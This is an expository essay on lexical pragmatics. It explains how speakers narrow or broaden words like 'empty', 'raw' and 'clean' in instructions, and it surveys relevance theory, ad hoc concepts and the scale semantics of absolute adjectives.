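# Narrowing and Broadening of Word Meanings in Instructions

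## What narrowing and broadening are

A speaker narrows a word by using it for fewer things than its standard meaning covers, as when "drink" means "drink alcohol". A speaker broadens a word by using it for things it does not strictly cover, as when "boiling" describes water that is only very hot. Linguists study narrowing and broadening in lexical pragmatics. Someone following an instruction who takes "empty" or "clean" more loosely than the speaker meant may do the wrong thing and believe the job is done.

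### Whorf's gasoline drums

A much-repeated example comes from Whorf (1941), *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*. Whorf was a linguist who worked for the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, where he read many hundreds of reports on how fires had started. He noticed that people were very careful around what they called "gasoline drums" but careless around "empty gasoline drums", where they smoked and tossed cigarette stubs about. The empty drums were perhaps more dangerous, because they still held explosive vapour.

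In his own text, Whorf describes the drums as a general pattern, with no site or date. Later retellings place him in a particular plant, with one storeroom for full drums and another for empty ones. The cases he describes alongside the drums are more specific. At one wood distillation plant, for example, people called the insulation on the stills "spun limestone", so nobody shielded it from flame, and it burned vigorously.

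Whorf claims that English speakers use "empty" in two senses. The first is nearly a synonym of "null and void, negative, inert". The second describes a container, regardless of any vapour, traces of liquid or stray rubbish inside. Someone calls the drums "empty" in the second sense, and the people nearby then behave as if the drums were inert.

This is thin evidence that the word caused the carelessness. Whorf offers no count of fires and no comparison with workers who called the drums something else, and a worker who did not know about the vapour would have smoked there whatever the label. The example still shows that "empty" can correctly include or exclude drums with vapour in them, depending on the instruction. A foreman who says "Count the empty drums" means to include them, while a fire officer who says "Store only empty drums near the forge" needs to exclude them.

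### The basic terms

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of. Its *standing meaning* is the meaning it has in the language, apart from any particular use. Wilson (2003), in *Relevance and lexical pragmatics*, calls this the encoded meaning. An *occasion* is a particular use of the word by someone, to someone, for some purpose.

Many philosophers explain a statement's meaning through its truth condition, which is what must be the case for the statement to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* starts from this view. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it has a corresponding *compliance condition*, which is what must be the case for someone to have carried it out.

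In *narrowing*, a speaker uses a word on some occasion for only some of the things its standing meaning covers. In *broadening*, the speaker uses it for all of those things and others as well. Carston (2010), in *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*, adds a mixed case, where the speaker includes things outside the standing meaning and leaves out some of the things within it. In her example, a couple, Tom and Mary, are walking along a busy street in good spirits when Mary says "Let's dance." She most likely wants them to walk closer together, lightly and in time with each other, which is not strictly dancing. What she has in mind may also exclude elaborate dancing that takes years of training.

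When a word is used on one occasion to express a concept different from its standing one, Carston calls the new concept an *ad hoc concept* and marks it with an asterisk, as in DANCE*. She roughly glosses another, RAW*, as "so grossly undercooked as to be virtually inedible". A diner who sends back a steak as raw in this sense has broadened the word, because the steak was partly cooked. Arguably he has also narrowed it, because his use excludes steak tartare, which is raw by the standing meaning but is meant to be eaten that way.

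*Modulation* is the general name for any such adjustment that no element of the sentence requires. It is optional, and Carston suggests that the standing meaning of "dance" needs no adjustment in "Children in most cultures dance spontaneously". She also insists that "narrowing" and "broadening" describe outcomes, and that one process of adjustment may produce both.

How narrowing or broadening a word changes what counts as compliance depends on the form of the instruction. If the speaker narrows "empty" in "Bring me an empty jar", fewer jars will do, and the job gets harder. Broadening a word can make a prohibition stricter. "Serve nothing raw" rules out more dishes if the head chef broadens "raw" to cover a steak that is pink inside.

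### Wilson's varieties

Wilson's example of narrowing is "All doctors drink". Taken literally, the sentence means only that doctors swallow liquids. A speaker would normally mean that they drink alcohol, or that they drink a good deal of it, so "drink" can be narrowed to different degrees. The same is true in the instruction "Don't drink before you drive". Nobody takes it to forbid water, but people disagree over whether it forbids one small beer.

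*Approximation* is a kind of broadening in which speakers apply a word with a fairly strict sense to cases that just miss it. Wilson applies "flat" to an ironing board, a garden, a neighbourhood, a country and the Earth, and listeners accept a different departure from flatness in each case. The linguist Peter Lasersohn calls these near misses a *pragmatic halo*; they differ from the strict meaning only in ways that do not matter on the occasion. Listeners may accept a near miss in one direction but not in the other. If a lecture is scheduled from 5.00 to 6.00, a student with several lectures to attend will accept a start a few minutes late and an end a few minutes early, but not the reverse. A sound engineer about to broadcast the lecture live can accept neither.

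*Category extension* means using the name of a category's best-known member for the whole category. It is easiest to see in brand names. People say "Hoover" for any vacuum cleaner and "Kleenex" for any disposable tissue. This differs from approximation, because another company's tissue is a full member of the wider category rather than a borderline Kleenex. Someone told to fetch a Kleenex complies fully by fetching a supermarket's own-brand tissue.

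*Hyperbole* and *metaphor* stretch the category further. "The water is boiling" is an approximation if the water is a degree or two below boiling point, and a hyperbole if it is only too hot for a comfortable bath. "Mary is a violet" is a metaphor, in which "violet" stands for delicate, unshowy, easily overlooked things, a category that includes the flowers.

Wilson does not think that these labels mark real divisions. There is no temperature at which "boiling" stops being an approximation and becomes a hyperbole, and "This injection will be painless" could be either. That seems right, and it means that separate rules for each case, such as a tolerance for approximations and a list of known metaphors, would need a boundary that speakers do not draw.

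### Four words in twelve instructions

Most of these examples are statements, but Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon*, use instructions. They observe that "Open the bottle" is usually a request to take out the cork or take off the cap. But a person can also open a corked bottle by sawing off the bottom, and on some occasion a speaker could want that, so the noun alone does not settle what "open" means. "Open the washing machine" normally means opening the lid, but when said to a plumber it may mean undoing the screws at the back.

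Adjectives behave in much the same way. The instructions below are illustrations, and do not come from any safety code.

| Word | Instruction | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| empty | Make sure the bottle is empty before you recycle it. | The drink is gone. A few drops may stay. |
| empty | Make sure the bottle is empty before you refill it with medicine. | Nothing remains that could mix with the medicine. Air may stay. |
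| empty | Make sure the gas bottle is empty before you weld it. | No flammable liquid, residue or vapour remains. An inert gas may fill it. |
| raw | Serve the carrots raw. | Nobody has cooked them. Peeling and slicing make no difference. |
| raw | Send the chicken back if it is raw. | Any chicken still pink in the middle goes back, however brown the skin. |
| raw | Send me the raw data. | The figures arrive as the instrument recorded them, without corrections. |
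| clean | Hang a clean spade in the shed. | The soil is off. Stains and germs may stay. |
| clean | Put clean glasses on the table. | No smear or spot shows. |
| clean | Hand the surgeon a clean scalpel. | No living microbes remain. An old stain in the steel may stay. |
| finished | Take her plate when she is finished. | She has stopped eating, whatever is left on the plate. |
| finished | Show me the report when it is finished, and I'll comment. | Every part is there. Typing errors may stay. |
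| finished | Send the report to the printer when it is finished. | Nobody intends to change anything further. |

The rows in each group of three do not always run from lax to strict. For "clean", a spotless wine glass would fail as a surgical instrument, and a sterile scalpel with a brown stain would fail as tableware, so neither standard implies the other. The same is true of "empty" for a gas bottle. A welder may accept a cylinder full of argon as empty, but a customer who had paid for the argon would not. An assistant that always applied the strictest standard to be safe would therefore first have to know which property the standard should be strict about.

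### What modulation is not

Several other things can make a word's contribution uncertain, and people easily mix them up. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, warns against confusing ambiguity with vagueness, inexplicitness and indexicality, and modulation should be distinguished just as carefully.

**Ambiguity.** An ambiguous word has more than one standing meaning, and the hearer has to choose one. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* describes the usual test, which is to write a sentence where a single use of the word must carry both meanings. If the word is ambiguous, the sentence should sound wrong. "The chicken and the data were both raw" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "raw" has a separate established sense in "raw data" (a word with several related senses like these is *polysemous*). "The wine bottle and the gas bottle are both empty" sounds fine, even if the speaker has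 a different standard of emptiness in mind for each. The paper cautions that such tests may be much harder to carry out than their users have thought, so results like these are only evidence.

The indexical "I" refers to John when John speaks and to Mary when Mary does, but unlike narrowing and broadening, this shift follows a rule in the word's standing meaning, which is that "I" refers to the speaker. *Pragmatic Enrichment* uses "saturation" for filling a slot that something in the sentence makes it obligatory to fill, and contrasts it with "free" processes, which hearers go through only to make sense of what the speaker is saying. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the sentence on an unsigned scrap of paper. A reader who finds "I am hungry" cannot work out who has to be hungry for it to be true, while a reader who finds Carston's sentence about children dancing has a complete thought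 to consider. The line between the two is disputed, because "Mark is short" also seems incomplete until the reader knows whether Mark is being compared with, say, basketball players. The philosophers whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls indexicalists infer that the sentence has a hidden slot for a standard of height. If "clean" and "empty" have slots like that, some of what the table shows is saturation rather than modulation.

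**Vagueness.** A vague word has borderline cases, and some doubt about them remains even when the occasion is fixed. Suppose everyone agrees that a bottle is going to the recycling plant and that a few drops do not matter. It may still be unclear whether the bottle counts as "empty" with a spoonful left in it, and that doubt comes from vagueness. With modulation, a change of occasion changes whether the word applies to a clear case. A bottle with three drops in it is plainly empty enough for recycling but plainly not for the medicine.

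The philosopher Paul Grice gave the name **implicature** to what a speaker conveys indirectly, beyond what she says. At a party, someone who remarks "That guest is thirsty" may be hinting that the hearer should offer him champagne. According to Recanati's *Primary pragmatic processes* (2003), one mark of an implicature is that ordinary hearers are aware of both what the speaker said and what she implied. By contrast, hearers typically don't notice adjustments to a word's meaning. As Wilson remarks of "That book puts me to sleep", it may never occur to the hearer to wonder whether the speaker actually fell asleep. A blunter test for instructions is to ask how someone went wrong. If a host says "Bring an empty bottle" before a walk to a spring, a guest who brings one and never fills it has missed the hint but done what the host said, whereas a guest whose bottle still has bleach in the bottom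 has not done what the host said. Carston reports a consensus that modulation is part of what the speaker says, not an implicature, but anyone who thinks that words keep their extensions fixed has reason to disagree.

### The question and four answers

Everything that follows depends on whether any word in an instruction has an extension (the set of things it applies to) that is independent of the occasion and that an AI could simply apply. Carston, Wilson and other relevance theorists hold that a word does have a stable extension, but that hearers start from it and build a concept for the occasion, which is the one the speaker wants them to act on. On a more conservative view, the extension stays fixed and the variation is loose talk. Calling a bottle with three drops in it "empty" is strictly false, but people let that pass when the drops do not matter. The philosopher Charles Travis, among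 others, holds that a word has no extension until somebody uses it on an occasion. Some linguists hold that the word's meaning itself has parts, such as what a thing is for, and that the context selects among them.

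## The view that hearers build an occasion-specific concept from a stable one

Relevance theory is an account of how people work out what a speaker means. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson set it out in a 1986 book. Robyn Carston, a linguist at University College London, later did much of the work on how it applies to words.

They intend it as cognitive science, a description of what happens in hearers' minds. In Vaccargiu's *Conversation with Robyn Carston* (2023), Carston says that Wilson and especially Sperber have been adamant that the theory must be held to empirical tests. They therefore need to explain how a hearer gets from a word's stable meaning to the concept he builds for the occasion, and why he stops where he does.

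### Relevance and the comprehension procedure

In this theory, relevance is a property of inputs, meaning anything that a mind takes in and processes. It depends on what Wilson calls *positive cognitive effects* and on *processing effort*. A positive cognitive effect may be a true conclusion that someone draws from the new information together with what she already believes, or a good reason to hold an old belief more firmly or to revise it. Processing effort is the work of perceiving, remembering and inferring. Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the more positive cognitive effects it has and the less effort it takes.

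Suppose a baker is waiting for the oven to reach 220 degrees, and a colleague tells her that it has. She concludes that the bread can go in. If the colleague had read out the temperature of every appliance in the kitchen, the baker could have drawn the same conclusion, but with more effort, so the list would have been less relevant to her. The theory allows only comparisons of this kind, with no unit for measuring effects or effort.

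Sperber and Wilson claim that human minds tend to seek out relevance because selection has favoured efficient minds. They also claim that because a speaker asks for the hearer's attention, he is entitled to expect her words to be worth the effort of understanding them. He may also expect them to be as relevant as her abilities and preferences allow, though she may not know everything he would like to know, or may not want to tell him.

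With these expectations, the hearer follows a simple procedure:

1. Start from the meaning that the words encode, and try out interpretations in the order in which they come to mind.
2. Stop at the first interpretation that is as relevant as expected, and take it to be what the speaker meant.

Carston calls this a "fast and frugal" heuristic, a rule of thumb that uses only a little of the available information. The hearer stops at the first satisfactory interpretation instead of listing the possible meanings and picking the best, which would take more effort than most remarks are worth. Relevance theorists think this usually works, because a speaker who wants to be understood will choose words whose first satisfactory interpretation is the one she intended.

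The search for relevance triggers an adjustment to a word's meaning. The hearer need not first notice that the literal meaning is false or absurd. As he searches, he works out together what the speaker explicitly said, which background assumptions she expects him to use, and what conclusions he should draw. Wilson stresses that the hearer does not have to settle these in order. If he already knows what kind of conclusion to expect, he can reason backwards from it to what the word must have meant.

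### A temperature, a dull book and a dance

In Wilson's main example, Peter suggests to Mary that they visit his aunt in hospital, and Mary replies, "I have a temperature." Everyone has some temperature, so Peter learns nothing from the literal meaning. But he expects her reply to be relevant to his suggestion. He already has in mind what he knows about temperatures, hospital visits and the connections between them, and different temperatures would have different consequences for the visit. He settles on an ad hoc concept, TEMPERATURE*, which covers temperatures high enough to make it unwise for Mary to visit his aunt.

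That explains why Peter narrows the word and how far. The narrower the range of temperatures, the more he can infer from Mary's having one. He narrows the range until he can infer an answer to his suggestion, and then has no reason to narrow it further, for example to temperatures that would put Mary herself in hospital. He would presumably have chosen a different range if he had only asked her to come to the phone.

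Wilson explains broadening in the same way. Peter asks Mary what she thinks of Martin's latest book, and she says, "That book puts me to sleep." Peter expects an opinion of the book, so he first thinks that books which put people to sleep are boring. This leads him to PUT TO SLEEP*, which covers everything that is boring in that way, whether or not anyone falls asleep. He would have reason to move towards the literal meaning only if this interpretation failed to satisfy him. Grice's account, if read as a description of the steps hearers go through, reverses this order, so that hearers try the literal meaning first and turn to a figurative one only if the literal one fails.

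Carston's example "Let's dance" is closer to an instruction, because it asks the hearer to do something. She imagines it said at a ball where the orchestra has just begun a waltz, at a Scottish ceilidh before a round for six people, at a party with loud rock music, and by Rudolf Nureyev to Margot Fonteyn. Each time, the speaker uses "dance" literally but for a narrower activity than the word covers. A hearer who was invited to waltz and danced a solo jig would not have done what the speaker asked. If the couple are already dancing, but listlessly, "Let's dance" may ask for livelier dancing, which is narrower still.

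When Mary makes the proposal to Tom on the busy street, he broadens the word "dance". Carston suggests that he works partly backwards, first guessing that Mary means that they are in special harmony tonight, that they could enjoy it more, and that they can walk gracefully together despite the crowd, and then adjusting "dance" until these thoughts follow from her proposal. The resulting concept covers their walking in step. A waltz between the shoppers would not obviously follow from the same thoughts.

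### "Raw" in two instructions

In her 2010 paper, Carston lists RAW*, glossed as grossly undercooked food, among the paraphrases that relevance theorists often give, next to TIRED*, "tired to the extent that one does not want to go out". She gives no example sentence or speaker for RAW*, though the gloss would fit a complaint in a restaurant. The two instructions below illustrate how the procedure would apply to "raw".

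A diner cuts into a steak, finds it cold and red in the middle, and tells the waiter, "Take this steak back, it's raw." The first half is a request, so the waiter expects the second half to give the reason for it. The standing meaning of "raw" covers food that nobody has cooked. The word also reminds him that raw meat is hard to chew and can make people ill, that most diners refuse to eat it, and that more time on the grill fixes it. With the plate in front of him, he thinks first that the diner won't eat the steak and that the kitchen can cook it more, which is enough to make sense of the request. He therefore takes "raw" to mean RAW*, meat too undercooked for this diner to eat, which applies to the steak even though its outside is brown. Because this gives him the reason he expected, he stops interpreting there.

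A waiter who insisted on the standing meaning of "raw" would reply that the steak is plainly cooked, which is true but unhelpful. He could still comply with the request, because "this" identifies the steak he should take to the kitchen, even if he completely misunderstands "raw". His mistake would show only if he came back with a new steak that was just as red. It would show sooner if he had a general instruction to send back anything raw, because he would then have to use the word to choose the plates.

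Suppose a head chef hands a new cook some sea bream and says, "Serve the fish raw." A whole bream with its scales and guts is raw by the word's standing meaning. But the cook knows that chefs who serve fish uncooked fillet and slice it, keep it cold, and often use fish frozen to kill parasites. She also expects the chef to want a dish that customers can eat safely. The instruction implies such a dish only if "raw" covers less than usual, so she narrows it to uncooked fish prepared to be eaten that way. These are the same two steps that widened the word for the waiter.

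The analysis of the steak is more convincing than that of the fish. A negation test that Allott describes in *Ad hoc concepts paper with Mark Textor* (2012) helps to show why. If someone says "John's a saint" and a friend replies "No, he's not a saint", the friend is denying that John is extremely kind and self-sacrificing, not that the Church has canonised him. She seems to be denying that SAINT* applies to John, which suggests that SAINT* was part of what the first speaker said.

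The steak passes this test. If the chef sends the plate out again with the message "It isn't raw, it's medium rare", he is denying that the steak is undercooked, since everyone already knew it had been grilled. But suppose the cook slices a bream straight from the market, and a colleague objects, "That isn't raw, nobody froze it." The objection is absurd, because the fish is raw, which is why someone should have frozen it. So safe preparation does not seem to be part of what "raw" means, even in this kitchen, and a cook who serves the bream unfrozen has still served it raw, though dangerously. She has to infer the need for safe preparation partly from "serve", since "Serve the fish grilled" also rules out scales and guts, and partly from what any cook should know about food safety.

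A relevance theorist can accept this and say that the cook inferred the safety requirement without adjusting "raw", since the procedure covers both kinds of inference. But then a plausible account of how a hearer could have narrowed a word is not enough to show that she did.

### What a word encodes

In all of these examples, the hearer starts from the concept the word encodes. Carston's 2010 paper takes this concept to be an *atom*, a mental symbol with no internal parts. The word "house" encodes HOUSE, without a definition. She compares the atom to an address in memory or the name of a file. The atom's meaning is just its extension, which the word inherits.

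The address gives the hearer access to stored information, which relevance theorists divide into two entries. The *logical entry* contains rules of inference. The linguist Benoît Leclercq's book chapter *Redefining Lexical Semantics and Pragmatics* gives the example of inferring "animal" from "cat". The *encyclopaedic entry* contains whatever else a person believes or can picture about cats, such as that they have whiskers and meow. It may include stereotypes that fit only some cats.

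Carston follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in thinking that concepts have no parts. After centuries of trying, people have found adequate definitions for very few words, such as "bachelor". Nobody can say what to add to "colour" to get "red", except red itself. Children also seem to learn "mother" and "red" before "parent" and "colour", which would be odd if the earlier concepts were built from the later ones.

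According to Carston, a hearer can start from a concept that has no parts and use the information in its file to reach another concept, without changing the original. The waiter's file on RAW includes the belief that diners refuse raw meat. He uses that belief to arrive at RAW*, while RAW still refers only to uncooked things.

On this view, "raw" has an extension that does not depend on the occasion. But someone who knew exactly which things it includes would still bring the diner the wrong steak, because the word's extension is only evidence of what the speaker wants.

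It is harder to say what gives the atom its extension. Leclercq takes up the linguist Magdalena Sztencel's argument that if the concept CAT does nothing but refer to cats, then nothing about it explains why it refers to cats and not to dogs. Fodor could reply that people are born with their concepts. But adults know at least 60,000 words, and Leclercq finds it hard to believe in that many innate concepts. Most relevance theorists think that people learn their concepts.

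Sztencel's *From Words to Concepts* raises another difficulty. Relevance theorists have always held that a sentence by itself does not express a complete thought that could be true or false. Yet if "raw" already refers to all and only uncooked things, "Raw fish is fish" seems to express a complete thought before any hearer has adjusted the word's meaning. In the interview with Vaccargiu, Carston no longer seems to think it matters much whether sentences do this. She is willing to let her opponents say that each sentence expresses a minimal proposition, provided they accept that this is typically not what the speaker means to communicate. Her concession is sensible and does not change the analysis of the steak.

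### Why hearers would bother to build a concept

Hearers following the procedure are supposed to save effort, yet relevance theorists claim that they constantly build new concepts. Leclercq (2023), in *Ad hoc concepts and the relevance heuristics*, examines this apparent paradox, which he credits to Wilson herself. In 2011 she asked why hearers don't first try the encoded concept, which they already have, and adjust it only if the result is unsatisfactory. That would take the least effort, particularly if the concept is an atom.

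Wilson suggested that a word encodes both a concept and an instruction to build an ad hoc concept from it. The hearer must then always build one, and can save effort only in how he does it. Leclercq gives several reasons for doubt, some of which come from Carston, who thought the idea "seems like overkill". Relevance theorists also say that a speaker sometimes means exactly the encoded concept. If the hearer must build even then, he has to reconstruct a concept he already had, which is more work than using it. If he can never arrive at the encoded concept, it is unclear why he stores it. The instruction would also be the same for every such word, and would tell hearers to do what the search for relevance was already supposed to make them do.

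By 2013 she had a different answer to the paradox, based on her 2002 suggestion that words might encode only templates for concepts, just as sentences give only templates for thoughts. In a note to the 2010 paper, she had set this idea aside but said that it had a great deal going for it. She now proposed that hearers do not test the encoded concept first, because there is no encoded concept to test. They have only a schema, which is too abstract to be part of anyone's thought, and they have to fill it in on every occasion. If that is right, "raw" by itself is not true of anything, so it lacks the stable extension it had in the 2010 account.

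Leclercq objects that if words encode only schemas, hearers must always build a concept, just as they must on Wilson's account. Carston could then no longer claim that the encoded concept is sometimes the one communicated.

In 2016 Carston gave up the schemas, offering her own reasons. She argued that a hearer uses stored information about the world to find the right concept, so a schema is unnecessary. She also argued that a child's first meanings for a word are full concepts, which the child grasps when people talk to her. The child could extract a schema only later, by comparing those concepts, and Carston could not see what purpose it would serve.

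Carston now thinks that people store a word with a family of established meanings (a claim that belongs to the account of structured word meanings). She tells Vaccargiu that a stored meaning is still only the starting point for inference, and that speakers very often communicate a concept that is not stored. Which meanings are stored differs from person to person. Carston has to work out what "colourful" means when someone says it of a piece of music, while musicians probably have that sense in memory. Similarly, a waiter who hears "raw" from annoyed diners every week may have stored "undercooked" as one of its meanings, while a new waiter has to infer it. Both take the steak back, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they inferred the meaning or remembered it.

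Leclercq observes that this does not remove the paradox, because the hearer could still try the stored meanings first. He rejects atomic concepts and thinks that a word instead gives access to a body of knowledge, a *meaning potential*, from which the hearer draws what he needs. On this view a word has no core meaning that the hearer ought to have tried first. Leclercq points out that relevance theorists took the idea of ad hoc concepts from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who also drew no line between a concept and general knowledge about the things it covers. Leclercq's proposal solves the paradox, but it removes the stable concept from which hearers were supposed to start. Carston notes that on Barsalou's view every concept is ad hoc, so concepts cannot be the meanings of words.

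Wilson's example of the dull book supports a more modest reply. Peter retrieves the literal meaning of "puts me to sleep" without effort, but he would need some effort to work out what Mary's sleeping had to do with his question. He already expects an opinion, so the idea that the book is boring comes to mind first, and the loose meaning takes less effort once the effort of drawing conclusions is included. This explains why hearers sometimes skip the literal meaning, but it gives no reason to think that they always do. Relevance theorists need that stronger claim less if, as Carston held in 2010, adjustment is optional.

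### What kind of thing the hearer ends up with

Carston admits that much about ad hoc concepts such as RAW* is unknown, even though the asterisk makes RAW* look like a technical term. She thinks that generally no word or phrase expresses an ad hoc concept exactly, so the paraphrases are only rough guides.

She suspects that many of them are not new, because people have more concepts than words. English has "tired", "weary", "sleepy" and "exhausted", but English speakers can probably think about finer differences. Some languages have a single word for an aunt or uncle. English doesn't, but its speakers have no trouble with the idea. When a speaker uses "tired" for one particular kind of tiredness, the hearer may only have to find a concept that he already has. That would be less work than building one, which weakens the paradox somewhat.

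Other occasion-specific concepts are new to the hearer. Carston imagines two people discussing Lionel, a colleague who publishes a lot but has had no fresh ideas for years. One says that in his latest paper he has taken ideas from several theories and "stewed them together". The other has never heard "stew" used like this. She knows about stewing meat, stewed tea, and people getting into a stew over lost keys, and she gathers that Lionel has mixed up other people's ideas and produced a mess. Carston says that, strictly, she has a kind of placeholder for whatever the speaker meant, and does not yet have a concept STEW*. She can draw the right conclusions from the placeholder without fully grasping it.

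Allott and the philosopher Mark Textor go further, arguing that ad hoc concepts are clusters of information that the hearer has ready for use in inference, and not concepts. SAINT* would be a collection of beliefs about kindness, self-sacrifice and so on. Some beliefs plainly belong to it, others plainly do not, and a few may be borderline. This makes it easier to see how a hearer forms an ad hoc concept, since he need only gather information, not produce a new atomic concept from an old one.

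They also deny that a change of extension is what matters, because an ad hoc concept can apply to exactly the same things as the encoded one. One example may be a foreman who says "That's petrol" when he sees a man light a cigarette beside an open can. He uses "petrol" for the same liquid as always, but he wants the man to think about fire, not price. The man could know exactly which liquids are petrol and still miss the warning, so "narrowing" and "broadening" don't help to describe this use of the word.

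Lionel's colleagues ask whether speaker and hearer need to end up with the same concept. If they do, communication should fail much more often than it seems to. Wilson observes that different assumptions come to mind for different hearers. During Wimbledon in 2003, many commentators called Roger Federer "the new Sampras". One listener might have thought mainly of Pete Sampras's natural talent and another of his many titles, and each would then have built a slightly different SAMPRAS*. But Carston notes that for Fodor and philosophers like him, concepts have to be things that different people can share.

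According to a reply in Carston's discussion of "stew", the hearer need only reach the conclusions the speaker intended. Both colleagues conclude that Lionel's paper is an unoriginal mess, and any remaining difference between their concepts does no harm. This reply works well for a single remark, and it also works for "Take this steak back, it's raw", because the diner and the waiter agree about the steak in front of them even if they would disagree about one slightly less red.

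It works less well for standing instructions. If the head chef tells the waiter to bring back anything raw, and they disagree about whether a warm but pink steak counts as raw, each may believe they understand the other until such a steak leaves the kitchen. Agreement about the cases the speaker had in mind does not guarantee agreement about later cases, which a standing instruction is also meant to cover.

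### Whether the account predicts anything

The procedure may be able to explain any outcome once the outcome is known. Whether the waiter takes "raw" to mean undercooked or literally uncooked, the explanation is that he chose the first interpretation that satisfied him.

Wilson makes similar complaints about other people's theories. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposes that hearers make an utterance more specific, up to what they judge to be the speaker's intended point. Wilson replies that this judgement is what needed explaining. The philosopher David Lewis says that the context sets a standard of precision, which she considers little more than a placeholder for an explanation. A critic could make the same objection to relevance theory's "expectations of relevance". Wilson's defence is that relevance theorists at least define relevance, in terms of effects and effort, while Levinson leaves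 his notion largely unexplained. The definition is an improvement, but without a way to measure effects or effort in advance, nobody can use it to predict where a hearer will stop.

The theory does better with comparisons. If hearers go beyond the encoded meaning only in search of relevance, doing so should take effort, and they should not do it when the context gives them no reason to. Carston cites experiments that tested this on people who hear "some" and conclude "not all". The results supported the view that this inference takes effort and depends on context, against the rival view that it is automatic. This is only indirect support for the account of "raw", because "not all" is usually treated as something the speaker implies, not as an adjusted word meaning. Carston describes the first priming experiments on adjusted words as initial encouragement. She also hopes that recordings of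 brain activity will measure effort better than timing can, since two tasks may take equally long while one demands more of the brain.

Carston ends the 2010 paper with seven questions on which she would welcome evidence. They include whether narrowing and broadening are really one process, and whether hearers infer the adjusted meaning from what they think the speaker intends or reach it merely by association, as the philosopher François Recanati suggests. Relevance theorists are committed to an answer to both, so experiments could prove them wrong. But she concedes that few of the open questions about ad hoc concepts are yet precise enough for serious experiments, and that one might even doubt whether such concepts exist.

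A waiter could use this theory to predict that a steak ordered rare has to be redder than usual before "raw" makes sense as a complaint, but not to predict how red it has to be. The prediction is probably true, but anyone who thinks that context affects how people use words would make it too.

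## The view that words have fixed extensions and are used loosely

Relevance theorists think that hearers start from the stable extension of "empty" and build another one for the occasion. On the more conservative view, "empty" always means containing nothing, and people simply don't object when someone calls a nearly empty bottle empty.

People's objections to loose use are good evidence for this view. The linguists Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, imagine a host who says, "Your glass is empty; let me get you another beer," and a guest who jokingly objects that there are still a few drops left. They argue that the joke works only if the host has, strictly speaking, said that the glass holds nothing at all. If the host had called the glass small, it would not have been funny for the guest to object by pointing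 at a smaller one.

One could try to defend the host's statement as true by giving "empty" a second established meaning that allows leftovers. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* points out that "nine o'clock" would then need a meaning that covers five minutes on either side of nine, and presumably further meanings for every longer and shorter interval. It is simpler to say that "nine o'clock" means exactly nine and that people often use it loosely.

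### Unger and Lewis on flatness

In 1975 the philosopher Peter Unger argued that words like "flat" are absolute terms, and that hardly anything is flat. Someone who calls a road flat must admit that a billiard table is flatter. But nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, because a flat thing has no bumps at all, so the road is not flat. A microscope shows that the billiard table is not flat either. Unger's larger purpose was to argue that "certain" works in the same way, and that people therefore know hardly anything.

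The philosopher David Lewis (1979) replied in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* that Unger changes the standard halfway through the argument. According to Lewis, whether "France is hexagonal" is acceptable depends on the standards of precision in force at that point in the conversation, and what people say can change them. If a speaker gets away with "Italy is boot-shaped", the standards are low, and "France is hexagonal" is true enough. If someone objects that Italy is not really shaped like a boot, the standards go up, and "France is hexagonal" is no longer true enough. Unger raises the standard for "flat" by bringing in the billiard table. The road fails the new standard, but the woman who called it flat a minute earlier was not wrong. Lewis could explain the joke about the beer in the same way, since the guest pretends that the standard is much higher than it is.

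Lewis also noticed that standards are easier to raise than to lower. If a foreman looks into a drum and asks "You call that empty?", he has probably raised the standard for the rest of the shift. His workers would struggle to lower it again by insisting that the drum is empty enough.

Scholars disagree about whether Lewis shares Unger's view of what "flat" means. Burnett, in *A Pragmatic Solution to the Paradox of Absolute Adjectives*, groups him with Unger as holding that the basic meaning of such words does not come in degrees. Siu, in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, places him near those who think that a change of standard changes what makes the sentence true. Lewis's phrase "true enough" fits either reading. As Wilson complained, Lewis also says little about how hearers know which standard is in force.

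### How a scale fixes a threshold

Unger relied mostly on intuitions about particular words. Kennedy and McNally offer a theory of adjectives that would explain those intuitions. In their theory, a gradable adjective maps each object to a *degree*, a point on a scale. "Tall" maps a person to her height, and "empty" maps a bottle to how empty it is. The bare adjective, with no "very" or "half" in front of it, requires this degree to reach a threshold:

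"x is A" is true if and only if m(x) ≥ θ

Here m(x) is the degree to which x is A, and θ (theta) is the threshold. For "tall", the threshold depends on the group the speaker has in mind for comparison. A boy can be tall for a six-year-old but short for a basketball player.

Scales differ in whether they have ends. The scale of height has no top, so "completely tall" sounds odd, and so does "completely short". The scale shared by "full" and "empty" has two ends, so a room can be completely full or completely empty. Other scales have only one end, so a product can be 100% pure but not 100% impure, and a pipe can be fully straight but hardly fully bent. Kennedy and McNally call a scale *closed* at any end it has.

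If a scale has no ends, the threshold has to come from the context. If it has an end, they claim, the threshold is normally there. "Empty", "full", "flat", "straight", "clean" and "closed" require the highest degree on their scales, while "wet", "dirty", "bent" and "open" require only some degree above the lowest. Following Unger, linguists call all of these *absolute adjectives* and call adjectives like "tall" *relative*. Strictly, then, opening a door one centimetre complies with an instruction to open it, but leaving a one-centimetre gap does not comply with an instruction to close it.

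Kennedy and McNally support this with inferences that English speakers accept. If the floor is drier than the worktop, the worktop is not dry, since nothing can be drier than something completely dry. But if one rod is longer than another, nothing follows about whether either is long.

Requests show the difference too. Burnett imagines two containers, neither tall, but one noticeably taller than the other. "Pass me the tall one" is clearly a request for the taller one. If neither container is close to empty, "Pass me the empty one" makes no sense, even if one holds less. Siu describes experiments in which Kristen Syrett and colleagues made similar requests of adults. Asked for "the long one", people handed over the longer of two objects, even if they had judged both to be long, or neither. They refused a request for "the full one" when both jars were only partly full, but accepted it when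 one was full and the other about two-thirds full.

Siu points out that these results also fit a weaker theory, in which the threshold for "full" varies with context, but only near the top. Syrett and colleagues acknowledge that people might have handed over a very nearly full jar.

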